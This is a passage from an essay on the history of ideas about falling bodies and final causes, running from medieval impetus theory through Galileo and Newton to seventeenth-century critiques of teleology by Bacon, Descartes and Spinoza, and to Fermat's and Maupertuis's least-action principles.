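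Buridan even applied impetus to the heavens. In his view, nothing resists the celestial spheres and they have no tendency toward a place of rest, so an impetus God gave them at the creation could keep them turning forever. They would not need the immaterial minds that Aristotle's followers had assigned to move them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes the impetus theory as thoroughly medieval. A stone's weight is still a form that carries it toward its natural place, and impetus is a second form that can conflict with the first. Motion still needs a cause for as long as it lasts. Buridan also still assumed that a constant cause has a constant effect, so he thought weight alone could not make a stone accelerate. He continued to accept that a body in empty space would fall instantly, although this hardly fits with a gradual build-up of impetus.

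But unlike a natural inclination, impetus has a direction without a destination. A stone's weight takes it to the centre and keeps it there, while impetus takes it wherever the thrower aimed and would never bring it to rest.

### Where is "down"?

Natural places had also begun to look doubtful. Ockham distrusted them partly because they are ends, and he tried without much success to explain them by efficient causes. Theology raised another difficulty. If God made a second world, would its earth fall toward the centre of that world or of ours? According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nicole Oresme* (2008), Oresme answered that heavy things in the other world would gather into a mass around their own centre. He didn't believe such a world existed, but he thought Aristotle had failed to show that it could not.

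According to a passage in INTERS's *The Existence of Other Worlds is Possible*, apparently by Oresme, the earth would still be in its natural place if it had an apple-sized hollow full of air at its centre. Natural place then seems to depend more on how heavy and light bodies are arranged around one another than on any heavy body occupying a particular point.

In 1543 the astronomer Nicolaus Copernicus argued that the Earth travels round the sun instead of resting at the centre of the cosmos. If so, stones that fall to the Earth can't be heading for that centre. Copernicus still thought they had a natural inclination. In the first book of *On the Revolutions* he suggested that heaviness is a natural desire, implanted by God, by which the parts of a globe come together, and that the sun, the moon and the planets probably have it too. A stone's goal was now the rest of the Earth. If someone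 moved the Earth to where the moon is, the stones would follow it, which is the opposite of what Aristotle had predicted.

Many people continued to believe in natural places long afterwards, including the young Galileo Galilei (1564–1642). In his early treatise on motion, in the translation from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, he writes that we cannot doubt that nature prescribed places near the centre of the world for heavy things. He questions only why "prudent nature" chose this order and not the opposite one.

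### Galileo's law of fall

In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo asked instead how the speed of a falling body increases. One of his characters lists some explanations of the increase, including attraction to the centre, then puts them aside. Galileo wanted to describe the acceleration before explaining it.

According to New Advent, Albert of Saxony, another Paris philosopher in Buridan's circle, had left open whether a falling body's speed grows with the distance it has fallen or with the time. Oresme seems to have preferred time. He also gave the first geometrical proof of an Oxford theorem that a body whose speed increases steadily covers the same distance in a given time as one moving at a constant speed equal to the first body's average. But he did not apply this general theorem to falling bodies.

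Galileo did, and his law follows in a few steps, here in modern symbols:

1. A body that starts from rest gains the same amount of speed, *g*, in every second, so after *t* seconds its speed is *gt*.
2. Its average speed over that time is half of this, ½*gt*.
3. The distance it has fallen is its average speed multiplied by the time, so *d* = ½*gt*².

Near the ground *g* is about 9.8 metres per second in every second, which gives these figures for a stone in the absence of air:

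| Second | Distance fallen in that second | Total distance | Speed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 9.8 m/s |
| Second | 14.7 m | 19.6 m | 19.6 m/s |
| Third | 24.5 m | 44.1 m | 29.4 m/s |

The distances in successive seconds are in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5, and the totals are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 9.

Galileo had no clock good enough to time a falling stone, so he slowed the fall. He cut a groove in a wooden beam about seven metres long, lined it with smooth parchment, raised one end by roughly 60 to 120 centimetres, and let a bronze ball roll down. During each run a thin stream of water flowed into a cup, and he compared the times by weighing the water. The ball covered a quarter of the beam in half the time it needed for the whole. He reports that he tried many other fractions, repeated the trials a hundred times, and always found that the distance was proportional to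 the square of the time.

With one end a cubit higher than the other, the ball takes about five seconds to roll down the beam. It would fall the same distance in 1.2 seconds. To get from the slope to vertical fall, Galileo assumed that a ball's speed at the bottom depends only on the height it has descended. The law then holds for both, with a smaller acceleration on the slope. He was much less successful at measuring *g*. His *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632) has an iron ball fall 100 cubits in five seconds, less than half the distance it would really fall in that time.

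Galileo could calculate a stone's fall from the time alone, without knowing its weight or its distance from any goal. When an Aristotelian in the *Dialogue* says everyone knows that the cause of falling is gravity, Galileo's spokesman replies that everyone knows it is *called* gravity. He thinks we understand what moves a stone down no better than what moves a thrown stone up after it leaves the hand.

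### Motion without a destination

Galileo also considered a ball that rolls down one slope and up another. If the surfaces are smooth, it climbs almost to the height from which it started. If the second slope is gentler, the ball has to travel further to reach that height. On a level surface it doesn't climb, so nothing slows or stops it.

For Galileo, a level surface followed the curve of the Earth, and *Buridan, Jean* remarks that in this respect Galileo was nearer to Buridan than to Newton. René Descartes stated the principle of inertia for straight lines, and Isaac Newton (1642–1727) made it the first law of motion in his *Principia* (1687). Under this law, a body stays at rest, or keeps moving in a straight line at the same speed, unless a force changes its state.

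Aristotle and Buridan had both asked what keeps a stone moving. Newton's law makes the question unnecessary, because only a change of speed or direction needs a cause. Rest also loses its special position. A stone on the deck of a steadily moving ship is at rest for the sailors and in motion for people on the shore, and the laws of motion work equally well for both. For Aristotle, a falling stone achieved something by coming to rest. But if we can describe the same stone as either resting or moving, rest can hardly be the state that completes it.

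This simplified the account of a cannonball's flight. According to *Albert of Saxony* in the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Albert divided the flight of a horizontally fired ball into three stages. The ball first flies straight, while its impetus is stronger than its weight, then follows a short curve in which the two combine, and finally drops straight down. On Galileo's account, the ball keeps its horizontal speed and falls from the moment it leaves the barrel, so there is no point at which forced motion ends and natural motion takes over. If we ignore air resistance, the ball is 4.9 metres below the line of the barrel after one second, however fast it was fired.

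### Newton's attraction

If a stone would otherwise stay where it was or move in a straight line, its acceleration toward the ground needs an explanation. The idea that the Earth pulls things was an old one. A medieval French manuscript on FromThePage already has the Earth pull all weight toward it, and pull heavier things more strongly. Newton made the pull mutual, extended it to all bodies, and said how strong it was. Two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂, whose centres are a distance *r* apart, attract each other with a force

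*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is the same number everywhere. For a stone of 1 kilogram at the Earth's surface, the force is about 9.8 newtons. The stone pulls the Earth up with exactly the same force, but the Earth has about 6 × 10²⁴ times as much mass, so it accelerates that many times less. While the stone falls 4.9 metres, the Earth rises by less than a billionth of the width of an atomic nucleus. A stone of 2 kilograms feels twice the force and also has twice the mass to accelerate, so it falls no faster.

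Newton checked the law against the moon. The moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so the Earth's pull should give it only 1/3,600 of a stone's acceleration. In one minute it should therefore drop 4.9 metres below a straight path, as far as a stone falls in one second, and it very nearly does. Aristotle had explained the heavens separately from the four elements and their falling, but Newton's law covered both a stone and the moon.

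Nobody can move the Earth to test Aristotle against Newton, but dropping an object on the moon also tests them. In 1971 the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer on the near side of the moon, and it fell to the moon's surface, away from the Earth. If the natural place of a heavy body were the centre of the Earth, or of Aristotle's cosmos, the hammer should have moved toward the Earth.

### A stone dropped through the Earth

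People have wondered since antiquity what would happen to a stone in a shaft through the centre of the Earth. Plutarch considered the question, and Knobloch (2012) mentions that the mathematician Leonhard Euler added it to one of his early theses as a statement for debate. For simplicity, suppose that the shaft is airless and runs from pole to pole, so that the Earth's rotation doesn't throw the stone against the wall.

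If the stone falls because the centre is its natural place, it stops there. In the French manuscript, stones thrown into the Earth reach the middle, the heaviest first, and stay there unless someone drags them out by force. Albert of Saxony, quoted in Duhem's *Research on the history of physical theories* (1990), held that a weight descends as a whole until its own centre is at the centre of the world, rather than each part seeking the centre for itself. In 1624 van Etten still had a millstone "hang in the air" at the middle. According to Darling's *hole-through-the-Earth problem*, he estimated that it would take more than two and a half days to get there, at a mile a minute.

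Oresme used impetus to reach a different answer. His stone arrives at the centre with all the impetus it has gained on the way down, so it goes past. Its weight then acts against the impetus, because beyond the centre "down" is back the way it came. When the impetus is gone, the stone falls back through the centre, and it continues to swing back and forth. Albert also discussed the shaft, in his questions on Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, and said the swings would grow smaller until the stone settled at the centre. Oresme's stone should do the same if, as he seems to have thought, impetus uses itself up in producing motion. In that case, both theories agree with Aristotle that the stone finally rests at the centre, but differ from his account of how it gets there.

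In Galileo's *Dialogue*, a cannonball rises as far beyond the Earth's centre as it fell to reach it, losing speed in the same way as it gained it. Darling calls this the first correct answer, which seems a little unfair to Oresme. Neither Galileo nor Oresme gives the right time for the journey. If a stone kept accelerating at 9.8 metres per second every second until it reached the centre, it would get there in 19 minutes and return to its starting point after 76.

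On Newton's theory the stone's acceleration changes as it falls. In an Earth of uniform density, the layers further from the centre than the stone pull it equally in all directions and have no overall effect. Only the matter nearer the centre counts, and as a result the pull is proportional to the stone's distance from the centre. If *R* is the Earth's radius, the acceleration at distance *r* is *gr*/*R*, always toward the middle. A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of rule, and the time for a full swing is

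*T* = 2π√(*R*/*g*)

With a radius of 6,371 kilometres, the round trip takes about 5,060 seconds, or 84 minutes. The stone passes the centre after 21 minutes at about 7.9 kilometres per second, reaches the far side after 42, and then returns. Without friction it would repeat the trip forever. The real Earth is denser toward the middle, which would shorten the journey by several minutes.

The centre still matters in Newton's calculation, but only because the pulls on the stone cancel out there. The stone moves fastest at that point, and nothing makes it stop. We can observe much the same thing in a pendulum, which also swings past its lowest point. This counts against the view that a falling body stops when it reaches the centre, but it doesn't decide between impetus and inertia, since the stone would pass the centre on either theory. The case for inertia came from how well Newton's whole system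 worked, including its account of the moon.

### What did this show about ends?

The new physics refuted natural places. Aristotle's theory implied that heavy bodies go to one particular location, and they do not.

Inclinations are harder to refute. Suppose one physicist believes that the stone in the shaft has a natural inclination and another does not. Both will use Newton's formula and get 84 minutes. The first physicist's extra belief adds nothing to the calculation, which is a good reason to leave inclinations out of mechanics. It does not prove that stones have none, because Newton's law gives the size and direction of a force but not what in a body is responsible for it. Someone who believes in powers, for example, can say that mass is a power directed at attracting other masses.

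It is much harder to say what the end of such an inclination would be. If a stone's end were to join the rest of the Earth, the moon, which obeys the same law, would have been falling toward that end for more than four billion years without reaching it. If the end were to accelerate as the law requires, the stone would achieve it at every moment, whether it was rising or falling. It could never fail, and the end would add nothing to the law.

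This argument about motion does not apply to the growth of teeth. Newton also did not think he had removed purpose from the world. In the *General Scholium*, which he added to the *Principia* in 1713, he wrote that we know God through his wise arrangement of things and through final causes. On this view, a stone could fall by gravity, without any inclination of its own, in a world that God had planned.

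Some of Newton's contemporaries thought he had brought inclinations back. Descartes had tried to explain heaviness by particles that push bodies down, and his followers expected any good explanation to rely on contact. A stone attracted by the Earth across empty space looked to them like one of Aristotle's stones seeking its place. Christiaan Huygens found the idea of attraction absurd. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz called it a scholastic occult quality, a hidden power that only renames the effect it is meant to explain.

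Newton agreed in his *Opticks* that we explain nothing by saying that each kind of thing has its own hidden quality, which produces the effects we see. But he thought it a great step to find two or three general principles of motion and show how the behaviour of all bodies follows from them, even if the causes of those principles remained unknown. He admitted in the *General Scholium* that he had not found the cause of gravity and said he would not invent one. In a 1693 letter to the theologian Richard Bentley, he even rejected the view that matter has an inborn power to act on distant matter with nothing in between.

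Newton's law does not explain how the Earth can affect a stone that it isn't touching, and Newton did not claim that it did. The law is a better answer to the charge that gravity is only a name. Aquinas could also say that one form explains several things, but he could not have calculated from the form of earth how far the moon should drop in a minute. Newton's law gave a figure for this, which astronomers could have found to be wrong.

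## What were the philosophical arguments against final causes?

Newton's physics did not need ends to explain why stones fall, but it left open whether teeth, or anything else in nature, might have them. Several seventeenth-century philosophers attacked final causes more directly. Ockham had already doubted that reason can find ends in mindless nature, and Buridan had denied that a future state can cause anything. The later critics added objections about method, God and human psychology, though few wanted to give up ends altogether.

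### Bacon: a search that bears no fruit

In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English lawyer and statesman, complains that philosophers have treated final causes as part of physics. He divides the study of natural causes into physics, which deals with matter and efficient causes, and metaphysics, which deals with forms and final causes. When people mix the two, he says, they settle for a final cause and stop looking for the physical one.

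Francis Bacon's examples of final causes include the claims that eyelashes are a fence for the eyes, that clouds are for watering the earth, and that leaves are for protecting fruit, the last of which Aristotle had also made. When such claims are made in physics, Bacon calls them "remoras", after the small fish that sailors believed could hold back a ship. He thinks Democritus investigated particular physical causes better than Plato or Aristotle did, because Democritus did not suppose that there was a mind behind the world.

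Bacon still believed that ends are real. He said that eyelashes protect the eyes, and that their physical cause is the tendency of hair to grow around moist openings. He regarded both explanations as true, "the one declaring an intention, the other a consequence only". He even thought physical causes reflect well on God, since a ruler who can get people to serve his plans without telling them is cleverer than one who has to explain his plans to everyone.

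Bacon was harsher in the *New Organon* of 1620, where he wrote that the final cause corrupts the sciences, except those concerned with human action. Three years later, in an enlarged Latin version of the *Advancement*, he compared final causes to virgins consecrated to God, who bear no children. Lucas John Mix suggests, in Science-Education-Research's *final causes are like virgins consecrated to God*, that Bacon meant this partly as praise, for knowledge of great worth but no practical use. Darwin and T. H. Huxley later spoke of "barren virgins" simply to dismiss final causes.

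The best reply to Bacon comes from the discovery that blood circulates. The chemist Robert Boyle (1627–1691) recalled asking William Harvey, once Bacon's physician, what first made him think of it. Harvey said he had noticed that the valves in the veins let blood pass toward the heart but not away from it, and could not believe nature had put so many valves there without a purpose. He then tied off veins in people's arms and estimated how much blood the heart pumps.

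Bacon could answer that these tests, not the purpose, established the circulation. But he had claimed that looking for ends holds back discovery, and here it helped start one. His criticism applies to people who stop once they have found an end, whereas Harvey went on to ask how the body achieves it.

### Descartes: God's purposes are hidden

Descartes gives a different reason in the fourth of his *Meditations* (1641):

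1. Natural things have ends only if God intended them to.
2. God is infinite and our minds are weak, so we cannot discover what he intended.
3. So the search for ends is useless in physics.

Descartes leaves the first premise unstated. In his *Principles of Philosophy* (I.28) he adds that we should not be so arrogant as to think we share in God's plans. He says we should instead treat God as an efficient cause and ask what follows from his attributes. *Nature's Perfection* describes how Descartes does this for the laws of motion. God never changes, so he preserves each body's motion just as it is at each moment. A ball released from a sling therefore flies off in a straight line instead of continuing in a circle. This explanation relies on God's constancy and does not require knowing his purposes.

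Pierre Gassendi, a French priest and philosopher, objected that some of God's purposes are obvious, and he too mentioned valves, those of the heart. Descartes replied that we should admire the maker of such things, but that God's purposes are all equally hidden from us. Boyle thought this too cautious. He agreed that nobody should hope to know all of God's purposes, but held that we may still know some (quoted in McDonough 2011, *The Heyday of Teleology and Early Modern Philosophy*). This seems right if there is a designer at all. Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine can often work out that a wheel drives the pump without knowing why the owner wanted water.

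Karen Detlefsen argues that Descartes could also have used final causes as hypotheses when he studied living bodies, and that he had no good reason to forbid it. He was willing to reason from hypotheses he believed to be false. In the *Principles* he explains how the earth might have formed gradually, although he says God created it complete. An anatomist could likewise suppose that every part of an animal helps to keep it alive, and look for what each part does, without making any claim about God's mind.

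Aristotle would reject the first premise of Descartes's argument. On his account, an ox's teeth grow for the sake of the ox, whatever any god intends, so we can find out what the teeth are for just by studying oxen. The argument is a problem mainly for people who agree with Aquinas that the ends of mindless things depend on God's knowledge.

### Does a falling stone know where the centre is?

Descartes made a separate objection to the scholastic explanation of falling. In his replies to the sixth set of objections to the *Meditations*, he recalls that when he was younger he thought of heaviness as a quality spread through a whole stone, yet able to pull with all its strength at the one point where somebody had tied a rope. He also supposed that it carried the stone toward the centre of the earth as if it knew where the centre was. Since only a mind can know anything, he concluded that he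 had formed his idea of heaviness from his idea of his own mind, which is present throughout his body and moves it.

According to Schmaltz in *Descartes's Critique of Scholastic Teleology*, Descartes charged that scholastic physics depends on a confused belief in "little souls" inside lifeless bodies. The charge is unfair as an account of what the scholastics taught, since Aquinas had said that the knowledge behind a stone's inclination belongs to God, not to the stone.

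This answer, however, leaves Aquinas open to an objection. He agrees with Descartes that nothing can tend toward an end unless some mind knows it. If that mind is God's, Descartes can reply that we do not know what God intends. Aquinas then has to argue, as Boyle later did, that we can discover at least some of God's purposes from what things regularly do.

An Aristotelian can instead deny that a tendency requires any knowledge. Descartes can't easily object, because he too writes of bodies "striving", as when a ball in a sling strives to move in a straight line. He explains elsewhere that he means only that the body will go that way unless something prevents it, not that it has a thought. The scholastics could explain a stone's tendency in the same way.

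Descartes might reply that the ball's straight path starts from where the ball already is, while the centre of the earth is thousands of kilometres from the stone. But a compass needle points north without knowing where north is, because the magnetic field around the needle turns it. The stone too needs only something nearby to direct its motion, and Descartes proposed that small particles push it down. Aristotle offered no such nearby cause, so even if his stone needs no knowledge, he still has to explain how a distant place can affect it.

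### What Descartes kept

Schmaltz finds three kinds of teleology that survive these criticisms. Human minds act for ends. God may also act for ends, but only ones he has freely created. The union of a human mind with its body also has a kind of finality, which Schmaltz thinks does not depend on God's purposes.

A badly made clock obeys the laws of nature as exactly as a good one, and we call it faulty only because we compare it with what its maker wanted. In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes says much the same about a sick body if we think of it purely as a machine. But a man with dropsy, a swelling caused by excess fluid, longs for a drink that will make him worse. Descartes thinks something has really gone wrong in this case, because thirst should help to preserve the whole person, who is a union of mind and body.

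The man's thirst seems to have an intrinsic end, whereas the clock's end is only imposed. Descartes did not attribute intrinsic ends to animals, which he regarded as machines without minds. He would therefore have to say that a thirsty dog with the same illness is faulty only by comparison with a healthy dog. That is hard to believe, because the drink harms the dog as much as the man.

### The power of opium

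Molière's last play, *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), ends with a mock medical examination in comic Latin. The examiners ask the candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they are delighted. Critics of scholastic philosophy have repeated the joke ever since. An Aristotelian who says that stones fall because of a natural inclination to fall seems to give the same kind of answer.

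Molière's candidate is ridiculous because he thinks there is nothing left to find out, but his answer does have some content. Suppose that a doctor gives his patients opium in a glass of wine at bedtime. They might fall asleep because of the wine, because it is late, or because they expect to. Someone who says that the opium has a power to cause sleep is denying that these other things are enough to explain it. He should expect opium to work at noon, without wine, and on a patient who doesn't know he has taken it. He also has a reason to look for the cause in the opium itself. In the early nineteenth century Friedrich Sertürner, a German pharmacist, separated morphine from opium and found that it put dogs to sleep.

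The scholastic answer about the stone also locates a cause in the stone's form, not in the air or in something pushing from above. This could be false, and Descartes thought it was. But Aristotle held that there is no further mechanism behind heaviness, so he could not defend his answer as the first step of an inquiry. Modern defenders of powers are in a better position, because they can leave it to physicists to discover how a power works.

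Oliver (2013), in *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology*, considers a related complaint, that an inner striving is a mysterious extra force that explains nothing. He replies that Aristotle adds no such force to matter, because matter always has a form that already directs it. This means inclinations are not something added to matter, but it doesn't make them more informative.

Molière's joke is about powers, and it doesn't apply to many explanations by ends. Opium has a power to cause sleep, but nobody thinks that opium exists for the sake of sleep or benefits when people sleep. Saying that eyelashes are for protecting the eyes also doesn't repeat what we wanted to explain, because eyelashes might have turned out to do nothing for the eyes.

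### Spinoza: ends as human inventions

Descartes thought that God's purposes were hidden. In the appendix to part I of the *Ethics* (1677), Baruch Spinoza (1632–1677), a Dutch philosopher, denies that God has any. He identifies God with nature and holds that everything follows necessarily from God's nature. Edwin Curley, who translated the *Ethics*, agrees with the French scholar Martial Gueroult that Spinoza was arguing against Descartes as well as the scholastics.

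Spinoza first explains why people believe in natural ends. We are born ignorant of the causes of things, but we know that we want what is useful to us and act to get it. So when we ask why something happened, we are satisfied once we hear what it was for. We also find many useful things that we did not make, such as eyes for seeing, plants and animals for food, and the sun for light, and we infer that somebody like us provided them. Storms, earthquakes and diseases are not useful to us, so people decided that the gods must be angry. Experience showed that good and bad luck come to the pious and the impious alike, but people then said that God's judgements are beyond human understanding. Spinoza thinks we might never have escaped this way of thinking without mathematics, which deals with the properties of figures and not with their purposes.

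This is a plausible account of how people come to believe that the sun exists to give them light. But people can reach a true belief for bad reasons, so the account does not show that there are no ends. It also concerns things that are useful to us, whereas Aristotle said that an ox's teeth are good for the ox. He could hardly have got this idea from how useful oxen are to farmers.

Spinoza next argues that the doctrine of ends turns nature upside down, because it treats causes as effects and effects as causes. Eyes produce sight, for example, but a believer in final causes explains the eyes by the sight. This is close to the medieval objection that an end comes too late to be a cause, and defenders of final causes can still give the old replies, that the form already exists in the parents or that a designer had sight in mind.

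McDonough thinks Spinoza was making a narrower point about perfection. Spinoza held that what God produces directly is more perfect than what comes later through many intermediate causes. If God had made the first things for the sake of the last, the last would have to be the best. Spinoza added that a God who acted for an end would lack something he wanted. Theologians answered that God acts to share his goodness, not because he needs anything. Spinoza knew this answer but rejected it, arguing that before creation there was nobody but God for whom God could act.

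Spinoza also mocks the way people defend divine purposes. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they say it fell in order to kill him. If you answer that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. If you say that the sea had become rough the day before and that a friend had invited him, they ask why the sea was rough and why the friend invited him at that time. They keep asking until you give up and appeal to the will of God, which Spinoza calls "the sanctuary of ignorance".

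Nobody can finish such a series of questions, and our failure to finish it is no evidence of a purpose. But Aristotle had made nearly the same point with his own example of a stone that hits a man. A defender of Aristotle can therefore concede that the stone from the roof fell for no purpose, because Aristotle's argument from regularity was about teeth, while the defenders of providence whom Spinoza had in mind were trying to find a purpose in a coincidence.

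McDonough argues that Spinoza's deepest disagreement with the tradition is about goodness. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that things tend toward an end because it is good. Spinoza says that we judge things good because we want them, not the other way around. Music is good for someone who is melancholy, bad for someone in mourning, and neither for someone who is deaf. If nothing is good in itself, the goodness of an outcome cannot explain why it comes about.

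But Spinoza's example of music shows only that different things are good for different people. Drought is bad for a tree whether or not anyone wants the tree to live. Spinoza says that each thing strives, as far as it can, to continue existing. McDonough takes this to mean that everything has self-preservation as an end, as people do, though he notes that the Latin can also mean that each thing merely tends to continue. On McDonough's reading, Spinoza denies that nature as a whole has a purpose but gives each thing an end of its own. Don Garrett concludes that Spinoza was closer to Aristotle on this subject than Descartes or Leibniz was. McDonough disagrees, because Aristotle's ends have to be good.

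### Boyle and Newton: from nature's ends to God's

Outside Spinoza's work, explanations by purpose were still common in seventeenth-century science. Boyle wrote one book against the idea that nature acts for ends, and another defending the idea that God does.

In *A Free Enquiry into the Vulgarly Received Notion of Nature* (1686), Robert Boyle criticises people who speak of nature as an agent that watches over the world as God's deputy. He thinks it dangerous to believe that anything except angels and human beings is intelligent, because people might then thank nature for what they owe to God. If nature were God's imperfect deputy, a plague might be one of its mistakes. Boyle prefers to think that plagues have a place in God's plan, even if we cannot see what it is. He compares the world to the great clock at Strasbourg, whose parts all carry out the maker's design although none of them understands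 it.

In *A Disquisition about the Final Causes of Natural Things* (1688), Boyle argues that God arranged matter so that its parts regularly bring about what God wants, as if they understood the ends and worked hard to achieve them. Boyle therefore accepts that birds have wings for flying, but he denies that anything in nature, apart from beings with minds, itself pursues an end.

Newton also wrote of final causes in the *General Scholium*. He thought that mechanical causes could not have made the planets all go round the sun in the same direction and in nearly the same plane, and that God had placed the stars very far apart so that gravity would not make them fall together. He rejected the view that everything exists by blind necessity, arguing that a necessity that is the same everywhere could not produce such a variety of things.

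Bacon's warning applies to Newton's argument about the planets. In 1796 the French astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested that the sun and planets had formed from a single rotating cloud, which would explain why the planets all orbit in the same direction. Astronomers now accept a version of his theory. Newton could still have said that God planned the cloud, but he was wrong to think there was no physical cause.

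### Had the ends really moved?

McDonough reports that the historian Margaret Osler, in a 1996 paper, argued that the mechanical philosophers kept final causes but reinterpreted them. Instead of attributing to each thing a nature with its own ends, they saw nature as a whole as the work of a divine craftsman and its ends as his. McDonough adds that this made efficient causes more important than ends. A rock could move other things by its own nature, but it had an end only because God had given it one. Oliver thinks Osler should have distinguished more clearly between the old and new kinds of final cause, because the new kind no longer had any connection with form.

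Laurence Carlin argued in 2012 that there had been no such change. In his view, Boyle believed in final causes in exactly the same way as Avicenna, Aquinas, Buridan and Suárez, because all five thought that an end requires a mind that represents it. On this reading, the medieval philosophers did not think a stone had a goal of its own, so Boyle did not break with them by denying it one.

Kochan, in *Animism and natural teleology from Avicenna to Boyle*, disputes this. He points out that Boyle considers only two explanations of why natural things behave as if they had goals, that nature thinks or that God directs it. Boyle never seriously considers Aristotle's view that a thing can aim at an end without thinking, but the medieval philosophers did. Avicenna says that when a man plays absent-mindedly with his beard, the action has an end in his imagination, although he has not reasoned about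 it. Aquinas held that God directs an acorn through the acorn's own nature.

Carlin is right that Aquinas and Boyle both trace the ends of mindless things to a mind, but it does not follow that they agreed about what is in the things themselves. Aquinas thinks an acorn is itself inclined to become an oak, while Boyle explains its growth only by God's intention and the motions of the acorn's parts. On this point Osler's account seems closer to the truth than Carlin's.

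Kochan also thinks that Boyle failed to keep inner ends out of his own science, as Osler had suggested. Boyle compared particles of air to hairs in a fleece of wool, which "endeavour" outward when squeezed. He said a bent bow has an inward principle that moves it until it reaches its proper position. For Kochan, this principle provides both the motion and its direction, so it serves as both an efficient and a final cause.

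The evidence that a bent bow or compressed air has a goal is weak. A bow does straighten when released, but many things regularly end in one state without aiming at it, and being straight does the bow no good. Boyle also said that the particles of air press outward because of their structure. If that structure explained their "endeavour", he had no need to suppose that being uncompressed was their goal.

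## Did the principle of least action bring ends back into physics?

We can use Newton's laws to work out a ball's motion moment by moment from where it is and how fast it is going. Physicists can also fix where the ball starts and finishes, compare the possible paths between the two points, and pick the one that makes a certain quantity as small as possible, or at least satisfies a related condition. Such a rule is called a variational principle. It seems to explain the ball's motion by where it ends up, as Aristotle explained the fall of a stone, and some who developed these rules thought they had found final causes in physics.

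### Fermat's quickest path

Light bends when it passes from air into water. In 1637 Descartes published the law it follows, which Willebrord Snell had found earlier. If we measure the ray's angle from a line perpendicular to the surface, the sine of the angle in air divided by the sine of the angle in water is always the same number. Descartes derived this by comparing light to a moving ball and assuming that light passes more easily through water than through air. Pierre de Fermat, a lawyer and mathematician in Toulouse, thought the derivation was fallacious and the assumption contrary to common sense. He proposed starting instead from the principle that nature acts by the shortest ways, by which he meant the quickest.

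In *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, a letter of 1 January 1662, Fermat answers a friend who doubted that a bent path could be quicker than a straight one. He imagines two points on opposite sides of a boundary, each 6 units from it and 16 units apart along it. Suppose light travels 2 units per unit of time on the first side and 1 on the second. The straight line between the points is 20 units long, half on each side, so light takes 5 units of time for the first half and 10 for the second, or 15 in all. If light crosses the boundary one unit further along, the path lengthens to 20.04 units but takes only 14.63, because less of it is on the slow side. The quickest path crosses about 4.95 units beyond the point where the straight line crosses, and takes 13.87.

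At the quickest crossing point, a tiny shift along the boundary loses as much time on one side as it saves on the other. If *α* and *β* are the ray's angles on the two sides, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of light there, this means that

sin *α* / *v*₁ = sin *β* / *v*₂

so the ratio of the sines is fixed, as Snell's law requires. Fermat had expected a different ratio from Descartes's, perhaps so close to it that observers couldn't tell the two apart. He was so surprised to get exactly the same one that he repeated the algebra several times.

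### The ray that would have to remember

Claude Clerselier, who published Descartes's letters, replied in May. In *Clerselier a Fermat*, he calls Fermat's principle moral rather than physical. He says that nature acts "without foresight, without choice", but would need knowledge to follow such a rule. He also asks why nature should save time rather than distance, since the straight line is shorter.

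Clerselier's best objection is that light at the surface of the water could reach any point on a circle around it in the same time, so the wish to be quick gives it no reason to head for one point rather than another. To choose correctly, it would have to remember where it came from and that it had been ordered to reach a certain place as fast as possible. Fermat replied that he had never claimed to know nature's secrets and had only offered a little help with geometry.

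Christiaan Huygens gave a better answer in 1678. He proposed that light is a wave, and that every point it reaches becomes the source of a new small wave. When a wave meets water at an angle, the part that enters first slows down first, so the whole front turns, as a row of marchers would if they walked at an angle from a road into mud. The wave's motion at each point doesn't depend on its earlier path or on where it will end up, yet we can derive Fermat's principle from it.

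### Leibniz's two kingdoms

Leibniz preferred Fermat's approach. Glick (2023), in *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics*, quotes his complaint that Descartes's proof by efficient causes was "not nearly as good", and his suspicion that Descartes had learned the law from Snell. In his *Specimen Dynamicum* (1695), Leibniz wrote that we can explain everything in nature in two ways, through a kingdom of power, or efficient causes, and through a kingdom of wisdom, or final causes, but he didn't think that light chooses its path.

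Leibniz thought that mechanical explanations and explanations by ends were each complete at their own level. On his view, every motion follows from earlier motions by mechanical laws, so no end is needed to explain it. But these laws are not logically necessary, so we can still ask why the world has them, and Leibniz answered that God chose them as the best. This answer appeals to God's reason, and Hamid (2018), in *Being And The Good*, finds that Leibniz, like the later scholastics, thought that any appeal to ends involves an appeal to reason.

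This deals with Clerselier's objection, because only the lawgiver has to know anything. But then the end belongs to God's plan, not to the ray. Leibniz thought final causes were also useful because they can lead us to laws before we know the mechanism. Fermat's work is only a fair example of this, since the law he derived had already been published.

### Maupertuis and nature's budget

In 1744 the French mathematician Pierre-Louis Maupertuis (1698–1759) proposed that nature minimizes a quantity he called "action", rather than time. As Veldman (2023) explains in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Maupertuis believed, with Newton, that light consists of particles that speed up in denser materials, in which case Fermat's path would not be the quickest. Maupertuis reasoned that nature has to do more to move a larger mass, or to move it faster or further, so he defined action as mass times speed times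 distance. If the speed changes along the way, we add up the action over each small piece of the path, which gives ∫*mv* d*s*.

For a ray of light, the principle of least action requires *v*₁ sin *α* = *v*₂ sin *β*. Exchanging the two speeds gives Fermat's condition for least time. The same bent ray therefore takes the least time if light slows down in water and has the least action if light speeds up there. Nobody could tell from the angles whether light minimised time, action or neither. In 1850 Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water, as Fermat had assumed.

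In 1746 Maupertuis extended his principle to collisions and to bodies at rest, and offered it as evidence of God, calling it "so wise, so worthy of the Supreme Being". Storni, in *Maupertuis's Principle of Least Action*, thinks such a universal principle fits badly with Maupertuis's view that knowledge comes from experience.

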